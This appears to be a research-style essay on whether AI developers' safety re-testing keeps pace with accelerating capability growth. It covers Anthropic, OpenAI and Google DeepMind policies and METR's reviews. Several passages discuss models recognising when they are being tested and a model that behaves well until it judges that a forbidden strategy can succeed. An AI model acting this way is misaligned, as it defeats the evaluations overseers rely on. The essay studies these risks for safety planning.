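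That isn't necessarily dangerous, because eight weeks of small changes may stay within the earlier evidence's range of validity, which is how much more capable a model can become before conclusions about its predecessor stop applying. To find out, the company has to compare each update with the version its testers are still examining. Suppose its policy requires a full check after any ten-point rise on some capability score, and each weekly update adds two points. Comparing each update with the previous week's version would never trigger a full check, because the rise would always be two points. Measured from the version under test, the rise reaches ten points at the fifth update, so the policy requires a new check three weeks before the testers finish the current one.

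## Expressing the comparison as a ratio

The company with weekly updates gains 16 points in the eight weeks that a full check takes, but under its policy the results cover a rise of only 10 points, so the ratio is 1.6. A ratio above 1 means that the results are out of date when they arrive, because the newest model has already gained more points than they cover.

A developer that can put numbers on three things can do the same calculation. Let g be the growth in capability per month, in points on some agreed score. Let D be the range of validity in the same points, so that conclusions about one model still apply to a successor up to D points more capable. Let R be the revalidation time in months. Capability takes D/g months to grow by D points, so the results about a model lapse D/g months after the testers start on it. They spend R of those months producing the results. The share of the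 results' useful life that has gone by the time they arrive is therefore

R ÷ (D/g) = gR/D.

This is a simple model, and the examples here use invented numbers. Suppose D is 6 points, g is 1 point a month and R is 3 months. The results last six months and take three to produce, so the ratio is 0.5. If growth doubles to 2 points a month, the ratio rises to 1 and the results lapse as soon as they are ready. If the developer then halves its revalidation time to six weeks, the ratio returns to 0.5. Faster research leaves the ratio unchanged as long as revalidation speeds up by the same factor.

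The ratio also measures workload. If every rise of D points requires a new check, g/D checks come due each month. Each check takes R months, so every month adds gR/D months of testing. One team can do one month of testing per month, so it keeps up as long as the ratio is at or below 1.

Keeping up in this sense can still leave gaps. At a ratio of 1, a team that starts a three-month check at the beginning of January has results at the end of March, just as they lapse, and has its next results at the end of June. In between, no finished check covers the newest models. At 0.5 there is no gap, because the second check ends just as the first set of results lapses. A developer with a ratio between 0.5 and 1 can avoid gaps only by overlapping its checks. It has to start each one within D/g − R months of the last, so if r is the ratio, it needs r/(1 − r) teams working at once. That is three teams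 at a ratio of 0.75 and nine at 0.9.

### When checks fall behind

Suppose growth reaches 4 points a month while D stays at 6 points and R at 3 months, which gives a ratio of 2. A check falls due every six weeks but takes three months, so the team finishes only four of the eight checks due in a year. If the team checks the models in order, the fourth model is seven and a half months old by the time its check finishes. It is then 30 points behind the newest model, which is five times the range of validity.

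The team can do better by abandoning the queue and always starting on the newest model. Its results are then three months old when they arrive, but by that time the newest model is still 12 points ahead of the one tested, twice the gap across which the results apply. Hiring a second team would clear the queue but wouldn't solve this problem, because each check would still take three months. More staff reduce staleness only if they shorten each check. Otherwise the developer has to find evidence that applies across a larger gap, or build more slowly.

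This is dangerous only if the company uses its newest models before the testers have finished with them. If it waits, for instance because it observes a fixed waiting period, it will have a long queue of unused models. A company with a queue of stronger models and competitors close behind has an obvious reason to use them early.

### One large step

The formula assumes that capability grows steadily, but developers build models one at a time. Suppose a company produces six models in a year, of which five add 1 point each and one adds 7. The total is 12 points, or an average of 1 point a month, so with D at 6 and R at 3 the ratio is still 0.5. But the seven-point step is larger than the six-point range of validity. When that model finishes training, none of the earlier results extend to it, and the company will have no adequate evidence about it for at least three months.

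A developer therefore has to compute the ratio and also compare its largest single step with D. If that step is larger than D, a low average doesn't help, and the developer can avoid relying on an unchecked model only by holding the model back until the check ends.

In practice this means planning for the largest plausible step, because the company can't be sure how big the step is until it has trained the model. If it staffs its testing for the average step, the testers will have time to spare on five of the six models and far too little on the one that has changed most. Extra care over the small steps doesn't make up for this. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recommends that Anthropic make more predictions of how its models will perform, which would help it recognize unexpected results.

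Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the capability jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview as several release cycles' worth. Anyone who had planned the checks on Mythos Preview around the average jump between earlier releases would have planned for only a fraction of the actual jump.

### How developers have set the range

Three developers wrote something like D into their early safety policies. Those policies mainly addressed dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, so the conclusion that held only over a limited range was that a model was still well short of the dangerous level. Evidence about alignment may go out of date sooner, since retraining can change how a model behaves without making it more capable. Still, the policies show what numbers companies chose when they had to set one.

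All three used effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a company doubles its computing power and finds a method that needs half as much computation for the same performance, its effective compute rises fourfold.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Google DeepMind roughly estimates that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

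The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a quick preliminary assessment and a comprehensive one. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the preliminary assessment checked whether six months had passed, or effective compute had grown more than fourfold, since the last comprehensive assessment. If either had happened, Anthropic had to do a new comprehensive assessment. The post objects that Anthropic promised to run the preliminary assessment only "routinely", which sets no deadline, and argues that it would have been better to commit to a comprehensive assessment every six months.

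Google DeepMind's version comes closest to the reasoning behind the ratio. The company planned warning tests that a model would pass while it was still at least a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning, away from a critical level. It planned to repeat the tests at the same interval, so a model that failed them would not reach the critical level before the next round. This works if testing and responding take no time. If g is 1 point a month, the interval is three months and the tests take another two, the margin has to be five points rather than three, plus whatever the model gains while the company prepares its safeguards. Google DeepMind addressed that additional gain by promising to pause development or deployment, or to add other protocols, if a model passed the warning tests before the safeguards were ready.

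The margin also has to cover measurement error. In a reply to the LessWrong post, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team conceded that the company's tests had significantly under-elicited its models, meaning the tests had not drawn out everything the models could do. They still thought the risk of having missed a dangerous model was low, because the measured scores were so far below the thresholds. A developer that needed its whole margin to cover the interval between tests could not have made that argument.

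Effective compute grows by multiplication, so g and D have to be in doublings for the ratio to work. A fourfold range, for example, is two doublings. The table gives the ratio for each company's trigger at three rates of growth, assuming that a check takes three months. The tenfold-a-year rate is invented. The other two are the ends of a range in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which Mowshowitz quotes. The report describes a development in which AI automates AI research and the gains compound, producing something like a thousandfold to ten-billionfold effective scale-up within a year. Anthropic considers this development the most relevant to its decisions.

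| Increase that triggers a new check | Ratio at tenfold growth a year | Ratio at thousandfold growth | Ratio at ten-billionfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI) | 0.83 | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| Fourfold (Anthropic) | 0.42 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind) | 0.32 | 0.96 | 3.2 |

At tenfold growth, even the strictest of the three rules is workable, but only with several teams. At thousandfold growth, the sixfold rule barely holds and the other two fail. At the top of Anthropic's range, a fourfold increase would happen about every three weeks, too often for a three-month check to keep up.

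The first column of ratios also shows how much the ratio depends on the choice of D. A developer could cut its ratio from 0.83 to 0.32 by replacing a twofold rule with a sixfold one, without testing faster or learning anything new about its models.

Time limits such as Anthropic's six months have a different weakness. If progress speeds up, a fixed period allows larger changes between checks. Time limits are still worth having as a backstop, because a measure based on training computation can miss improvements from fine-tuning or better tools.

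### What replaced the multiples

All three companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that its existing safeguards don't cover. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework used "alert thresholds" that could lead to further assessment when a model reached them. Version 3.1 adds a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels. According to the summary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger a proportionate assessment once a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches a critical level.

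In 2026, Anthropic rebuilt its policy around published risk reports, which it aims to submit to independent reviewers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that the reports come out every three to six months and that a system card accompanies each model release. Between reports, the trigger is whether a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report.

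The change is reasonable because what a model can do matters more than what went into it. But when the threshold was a multiple of compute, the company's staff at least knew when the next check was due and could not easily dispute it. Under "significantly more capable", whoever makes the judgement decides D, often while a release is waiting on the answer.

### An attempt to argue for a range

A company could also work out D from its evidence, by asking which facts a safety conclusion depends on and what would change them. Anthropic (2025) tried this in a report on sabotage, which it defined as harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It mainly assessed Claude Opus 4 and judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. The report was a pilot because Opus 4 had not reached the level at which Anthropic's policy required one.

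The conclusion rested on thirteen claims, and Anthropic gave examples of what would cast doubt on each one. Several examples concerned capability, including a gain in reasoning ability over Opus 4 equal to three months of frontier progress at the pace of early 2025. Tying the pace to a date neatly avoids the problem with time limits, since the amount of progress stays the same however fast later models improve. Another example was a model that failed less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the company's tests of sabotage skill.

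Anthropic also assumed that no single release would be a dramatic improvement. That assumption would fail if a new model had at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning as its predecessor, or gained as much from pretraining as a fivefold increase in computation would bring. The predecessor is the last covered model in serious use, which need not be Opus 4. Three successive models could therefore each stay just under the fivefold limit, and the third would have had almost 125 times as much training as Opus 4. Anthropic could catch this cumulative growth only with the limits it measured from Opus 4 itself.

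Some of the examples did not involve a stronger model. The conclusion would also need to be reassessed if the company used a model in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it was doing, or if a critical safety function ran without routine expert review. So the evidence can become outdated while g is zero, because people have started to use the same model differently.

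Anthropic expected to repeat at least part of its audit for nearly every newly fine-tuned model, even one inside the range. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, had a lightweight audit before release, with an automated auditor and two existing sets of tests. Anthropic considered this enough because it had built Opus 4.1 in a way that should make it behave much like Opus 4. The only exceptions were small "patches" that used less than 5% of the original model's fine-tuning computation and that Anthropic didn't expect to alter the model's alignment. R is short for a model inside the range and long for one outside it, which makes it tempting to decide that a model is inside.

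Anthropic decided that its report did not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, which were both released before the report was finished. Sonnet 4.5 had additional capabilities, and both models showed more evaluation awareness, meaning that they more often recognised when they were being tested. This weakens any conclusion that depends on tests. Greater evaluation awareness was the only reason Anthropic gave for excluding Haiku 4.5, and a developer that looked only at a capability score could easily have missed it.

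The report's dates give a small example of the ratio. Anthropic stopped collecting most of its evidence on 20 August 2025 and finished the report on 26 October. In those nine and a half weeks, it released two models that the conclusions did not apply to.

METR reviewed the argument with access to unpublished material. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low, that Opus 4.1 fell within the stated scope, and that the risk would also be low for other models within that scope. The review is good evidence that a developer can make an argument that covers a range of models and have outsiders examine it. It is weaker evidence for the particular numbers, because METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute. Anthropic also removed from the public version the details of how Opus 4.1's training differed from Opus 4's. METR thought this was reasonable, but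 it means other readers cannot judge how far the conclusions were being extended.

METR also thought that evaluation awareness might have affected the alignment tests more than Anthropic allowed for. A model might learn to recognise a test without any visible reasoning about it. If Opus 4 did this, the original conclusion was less secure than it looked, and so was every conclusion Anthropic extended from it to Opus 4.1. METR was not very worried in this case, largely because Opus 4's capabilities were so limited, but that reason does not apply to much stronger models.

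### Sudden change with scale

A fixed D implies that a small enough rise in capability can't bring a large change in behaviour. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale" as one limitation of its August 2026 assessment. A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. This limitation is serious because part of the report's case against hidden misalignment rests on experience with earlier Anthropic models.

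Mowshowitz thinks the concern deserves more weight than Anthropic gives it. A model that understands the risks of a forbidden strategy won't attempt it while it expects to fail. It might therefore keep behaving well for some time after gaining the necessary ability, then attempt the strategy when it judges that the odds have improved. He compares this to people who avoid doing anything irreversible until they are cornered or very sure of themselves. As with Yudkowsky's AI that can hide almost all of its actions, testers could measure every capability correctly, find only a small rise since the last check, and still be wrong to rely on the old results.

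If that is right, D varies with the level of capability, even for a single developer. Results might hold for six points beyond one level and less than one point beyond another, and nobody would know where D was small until a model had already crossed one of those ranges.

A developer can at least count how many of its conclusions about an old model still held for successors that were one, three or six points stronger. The comparison of older and newer models from nine product families is discouraging, because a buyer who trusted the old results would have been wrong about four families after a single version change. Such a record could show that a proposed D is too large, but it couldn't show that D is small enough to guard against a kind of change that hasn't happened yet.

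### Who decides how far the evidence reaches

A company can time its checks and estimate g from test scores, but D comes mostly from judgement. D is also the easiest of the three to change, since widening it takes no research or testing.

Informed judgements can differ, as they did over the August 2026 report. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automated research as an early-warning threshold. In the worked example, this doubling takes the ratio from 0.5 to 1. Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its progress by less than that. It shared a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data with METR, whose *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. If two well-informed organisations can't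 settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, they would probably have as much trouble agreeing how far past it old results still apply.

The evidence for such judgements can be thin. The corresponding finding in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which METR reviewed in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Outside review sometimes adds little. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work on the August report as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report itself, which is much less information than METR had in 2025.

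Companies can also change their thresholds. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would rewrite the threshold or otherwise disregard it. He credits Anthropic and OpenAI with mostly sensible release decisions so far, and he expects them to act on an obvious danger even when no rule obliges them to. But this means trusting the companies' judgement at the time, which fixing D in advance was meant to avoid.

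Anthropic once avoided this problem. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 recalls a commitment to write such a report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that the company would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. This in effect sets D to zero. The formula no longer works, because it divides by D, but the comparison becomes simpler. Every stronger model needs its own check, and the developer keeps up if R is no longer than the time between models. However, the developer has to do the work even for a trivial improvement. It also still has to decide which of two models is more capable, though that is usually easier than deciding by how much.

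### Capability is not one number

The formula uses a single score for capability, but a model can improve much faster in one respect than in another. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers an internal system, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mowshowitz equates that lead with about a month of progress. With a hypothetical D of 6 points on that index, Model 2 would have used a quarter of the range.

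The same model looks like a much bigger step on a test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved in their work. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff entirely, so Model 2 closed more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5 and that threshold. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't bother to give it a wide range of other skills.

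A single ratio based on the index would therefore have missed the change that matters most for how fast later models arrive. A developer would do better to calculate a separate ratio for each ability on which its safety conclusions depend, such as hiding its reasoning, recognising tests or carrying out long plans, and to act on the highest result. Each ability needs its own score and its own D, but a good score would be hard to construct for most of them, and some scores that companies used to rely on no longer work.

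Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). When every new model gets full marks, measured growth is zero and so is the ratio, however fast the models are improving. A developer that calculates a very low ratio should check that its tests can still measure improvement before being reassured by the result.

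## How fast capabilities are growing

A developer needs an estimate of g, the monthly growth in capability, to know whether its checks are keeping up. Most available estimates come from two scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before, but they are least reliable for the newest models, the ones a developer has to check.

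### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test can't tell apart models that all score close to 0% or close to 100%. Models improve so quickly that they spend little time between these extremes, so no single test covers enough years to show whether progress is speeding up.

The index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes, gets around this by joining tests together. It assigns each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty b and a slope s, so that

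expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − b))).

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The calculation finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. In 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026).

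The formula also shows why progress is hard to see on an easy test. If s is 0.2, a model that starts at the test's difficulty level and gains five points goes from 50% to 73%. A model that starts 20 points higher and gains the same five points goes from 98.2% to 99.3%, a difference that a few faulty questions could obscure. The index can stay informative only if Epoch keeps adding harder tests.

Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch's index, AECI, for its released and unreleased models, partly from internal tests. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that AECI gives more weight to coding and to tasks a model carries out by itself, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's index. The two scales don't match exactly, so their scores can't be compared directly.

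*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a test can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so a claim that progress is "twice as fast" depends on how the index spaces its points. This is a serious problem for claims based on a gentle upward curve, because stretching a scale smoothly can turn a straight line into a curve. It matters less for a sharp bend, which smooth stretching can't produce from a straight line. If the scale had an abrupt stretch at some score, every developer's line should bend at that score, whatever the date.

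### Time horizon

METR measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a skilled person. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of its tasks, and takes an average of their successful times. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon and t is the time a person needs, the curve is

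chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(log h − log t))).

An agent with a 50% horizon of length h should succeed half the time on tasks of that length. It is reliable only on much shorter tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 to 14 hours, depending on the version of the estimate, but an 80% horizon of about one hour.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People often mistake the horizon for the time an agent can work alone. If the hypothetical three-day agent works three times as fast as a person, each of its jobs would take a person more than five working weeks.

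The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, produce results that a program can score, and require no knowledge of a particular company's code or customers. METR likens a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result rather than running automatic tests.

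Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also criticises the mix of tasks. Of 170 tasks in the suite, 66 were single steps that take a person at most 30 seconds, and seven were complex AI research tasks that take at least eight hours. The other 97 ranged from about a minute to 30 hours. The estimates for the strongest models therefore depend on a small part of the suite.

When METR first published its results in March 2025, the time horizon was doubling about every seven months, which is growth of a little more than threefold a year. In early 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the revised data that horizons were by then growing about tenfold a year, doubling about every three and a half months. In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave the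 doubling time as four months, which is eightfold growth a year.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed study of whether progress has sped up recently is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

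METR estimates that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in two. That is a big change for anyone checking models, although AI Impacts, which measures jumps against the past trend, would count a year of this growth as less than one year ahead of the trend.

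The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the data, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

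These differences determine whether a developer can keep up. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend in METR's graph at about 29 AECI points a year, so the earlier rate must have been about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. The table again assumes that a check's results apply to models up to six points stronger and that a check takes three months. Both numbers are invented, but the table shows how much depends on the speed-up.

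| Speed-up over the earlier rate | AECI points a month | Months until results lapse | Ratio with a three-month check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 4.8 | 0.63 |
| 1.1 (lowest alternative) | 1.4 | 4.4 | 0.69 |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.75 | 3.4 | 0.88 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative) | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

At the old rate, the developer would have had its results almost two months before they lapsed, but at METR's main estimate they arrive about two weeks too late. Even at the lower end of the confidence interval, 1.5, the ratio is 0.94, which leaves almost no room for delay.

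METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and thinks other factors probably had more influence in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. If AI is the main cause, each better model helps to build the next one sooner, and a developer that plans its alignment checks around today's rate will soon be short of time again.

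Readers can't examine most of the evidence behind this. METR reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. METR also warns that much of this material could be interpreted in more than one way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is hinting that the full case is stronger than the public one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He may be right, but the public can't check, and METR itself did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

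Anthropic's public August report put the speed-up below two and was less alarming than the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

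The estimate of 1.9 is just below Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is a doubling. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, though she did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. The confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to distinguish 1.9 from 2.0, and a developer whose checks are already late at 1.9 shouldn't wait for the question to be settled.

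### Claude Mythos Preview: a step or a faster trend

A single large step and a permanently faster trend look alike at first. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, and Todd estimates that the gain on AECI in those two months would have taken about six at the earlier pace. When Anthropic fitted a trend line with a bend at an earlier release, growth became 1.86 times as fast if the bend was at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times as fast if it was one model later, at Opus 4.6. The estimates differ this much because so few models come after the bend. Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend.

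Soon afterwards, Todd considered four explanations. The result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could be catching up after lagging on the index. The company could have used an unusually large amount of computation for training. AI might be learning general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that carry over from short tasks to much longer ones. Or AI might already be making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

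Todd thought the first two explanations most likely. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as the previous model, which suggested that it was about five times as large. A company can't keep scaling up its training runs at that rate, so the extra computation would have brought later progress forward rather than making progress permanently faster. When others converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale and compared the model with OpenAI's and Google's, it was roughly on trend. That fits with Anthropic catching up, but as someone pointed out in reply to Todd, the conversion used Anthropic's own scores, so it wasn't independent.

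Todd doubted the last explanation. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, put the figure nearer 1.6. Because research also needs computing power, that productivity gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The researchers who built Mythos Preview also had only weaker models to help them, and Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

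More models have since come out. Mowshowitz accepts that one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased internal models that METR added to the graph rule this out. With those models included, the estimated speed-up is about 1.9, up from about 1.7 in an earlier system card.

The results from internal models rule out a jump with no speedup after it, but not a jump followed by faster growth. dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data well. If the faster growth starts ten weeks after the jump, to allow time for the new model to affect research, the multiple is 1.69. dprkay tentatively concludes that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached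 double the old rate. dprkay also notes that the error bars are wide enough that all of this could be noise.

METR's finding about training computation doesn't settle whether a big training run caused the step. It might mean only that computation has not been growing faster over the whole period, in which case one unusually large run could still be the cause. A later disclosure makes very large runs look less important. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each. But Mythos Preview might be an exception.

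The newest figures support a faster trend, with or without a step at the start. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published scores for the company's unreleased models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lifland (2026) notes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that one internal model scored 186.3 on AECI, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best publicly available model. According to a reply to that post, Anthropic's best internal score rose by 4.5 points in about two months, between September and November. That is about 27 points a year, close to METR's trend and nearly twice the rate before October 2025.

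If capabilities rose in a single step, a developer could hold one model back for an unusually long check and then return to its old schedule. If growth has become permanently faster, every later check has to be shorter or cover a wider range. A step followed by faster growth, as in dprkay's version, requires both the one-time delay and the change to later checks. The step was about eight points, so it alone would have exceeded the hypothetical six-point range.

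### When the tests run out

In November METR published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Time horizons were already hard to measure. Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference equal to more than 14 months of growth if horizons double every four months.

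A model could therefore be a year ahead of the trend without the test showing it. The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* raises this possibility for Opus 4.6. It also points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. The time horizon shows trends over several years well, but a developer deciding whether its last alignment check still applies needs to compare two models released a few months apart.

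Time horizons are harder to measure for stronger models because they complete nearly every task in the suite. Todd expected Mythos Preview to have a horizon of around 40 hours, but the longest task took a person 30 hours. When METR added an early version of the model to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Above that level, the estimate depends on a handful of tasks, and METR has only guessed how long a person would need for some of the long ones. If one model can do 40-hour tasks and its successor can do 400-hour tasks, both may fail only the same two broken tasks and get almost the same score.

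METR's update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

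The failure at designing evaluations matters especially here, because AI that speeds up research more than it speeds up checking raises the ratio. But one poor result doesn't show that models will stay bad at designing evaluations. METR's staff set a high standard, and models have improved quickly at many things they once did badly.

Pretraining loss is an alternative that doesn't depend on finding harder tasks. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and it falls as those predictions improve. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but notes that it is independent of the reinforcement learning that follows. A developer could therefore use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at coding or hacking without changing its pretraining loss. As more of the gains come from post-training, pretraining loss reflects less of what a safety tester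 needs to know.

### The case against continued acceleration

One sceptical reading accepts that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed but denies that AI is now speeding up its own development. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observes that progress in OpenAI's models sped up by about a factor of two in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models show a similar change, but not until late 2025. The pace of the industry's frontier therefore didn't double twice, because each company sped up once, perhaps in both cases through large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning.

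This would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. The comparison period starts in March 2024, so it already contains much of OpenAI's faster progress, and a later speed-up at Anthropic changes the combined trend less. This explanation also fits METR's view that factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. A gain from adopting a better training method may be hard to repeat. *METR Time Horizons* predicted on similar grounds that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow as fast.

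The scores from autumn 2026 don't yet show that slowdown. METR's result was also higher than some well-informed people had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Even if nostalgebraist is right about the cause, a developer still has half as much time between equal gains as it used to. The cause mainly affects whether that time will keep shrinking.

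It is also unclear whether the acceleration extends beyond tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures. These mostly test programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately targeted. A fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up, but it had too little data from before reasoning models to support a firm conclusion.

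In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. Extrapolating from the Epoch Capabilities Index gives the best models of 1 September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the central estimate for real work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes). He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because their designers need to mark them automatically.

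Some of the gap comes from the way people define a task. Employees who know the code finish a job faster than the outsiders METR pays, so the same job counts as shorter inside a company. Some requests in a company's records may also be impossible. If more than one in five requests is impossible at every length, no model can reach 80% success. Naam answers this objection and others in an addendum. These effects are unlikely to account for a factor of 133. The comparison is good evidence that a benchmark horizon of a day doesn't mean a model can reliably do a day of someone's job.

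Naam's analysis is weaker evidence about acceleration at Anthropic, because he had little or no data from that company. He calls the company's redactions irresponsible, given that it expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks while still failing at many ordinary ones.

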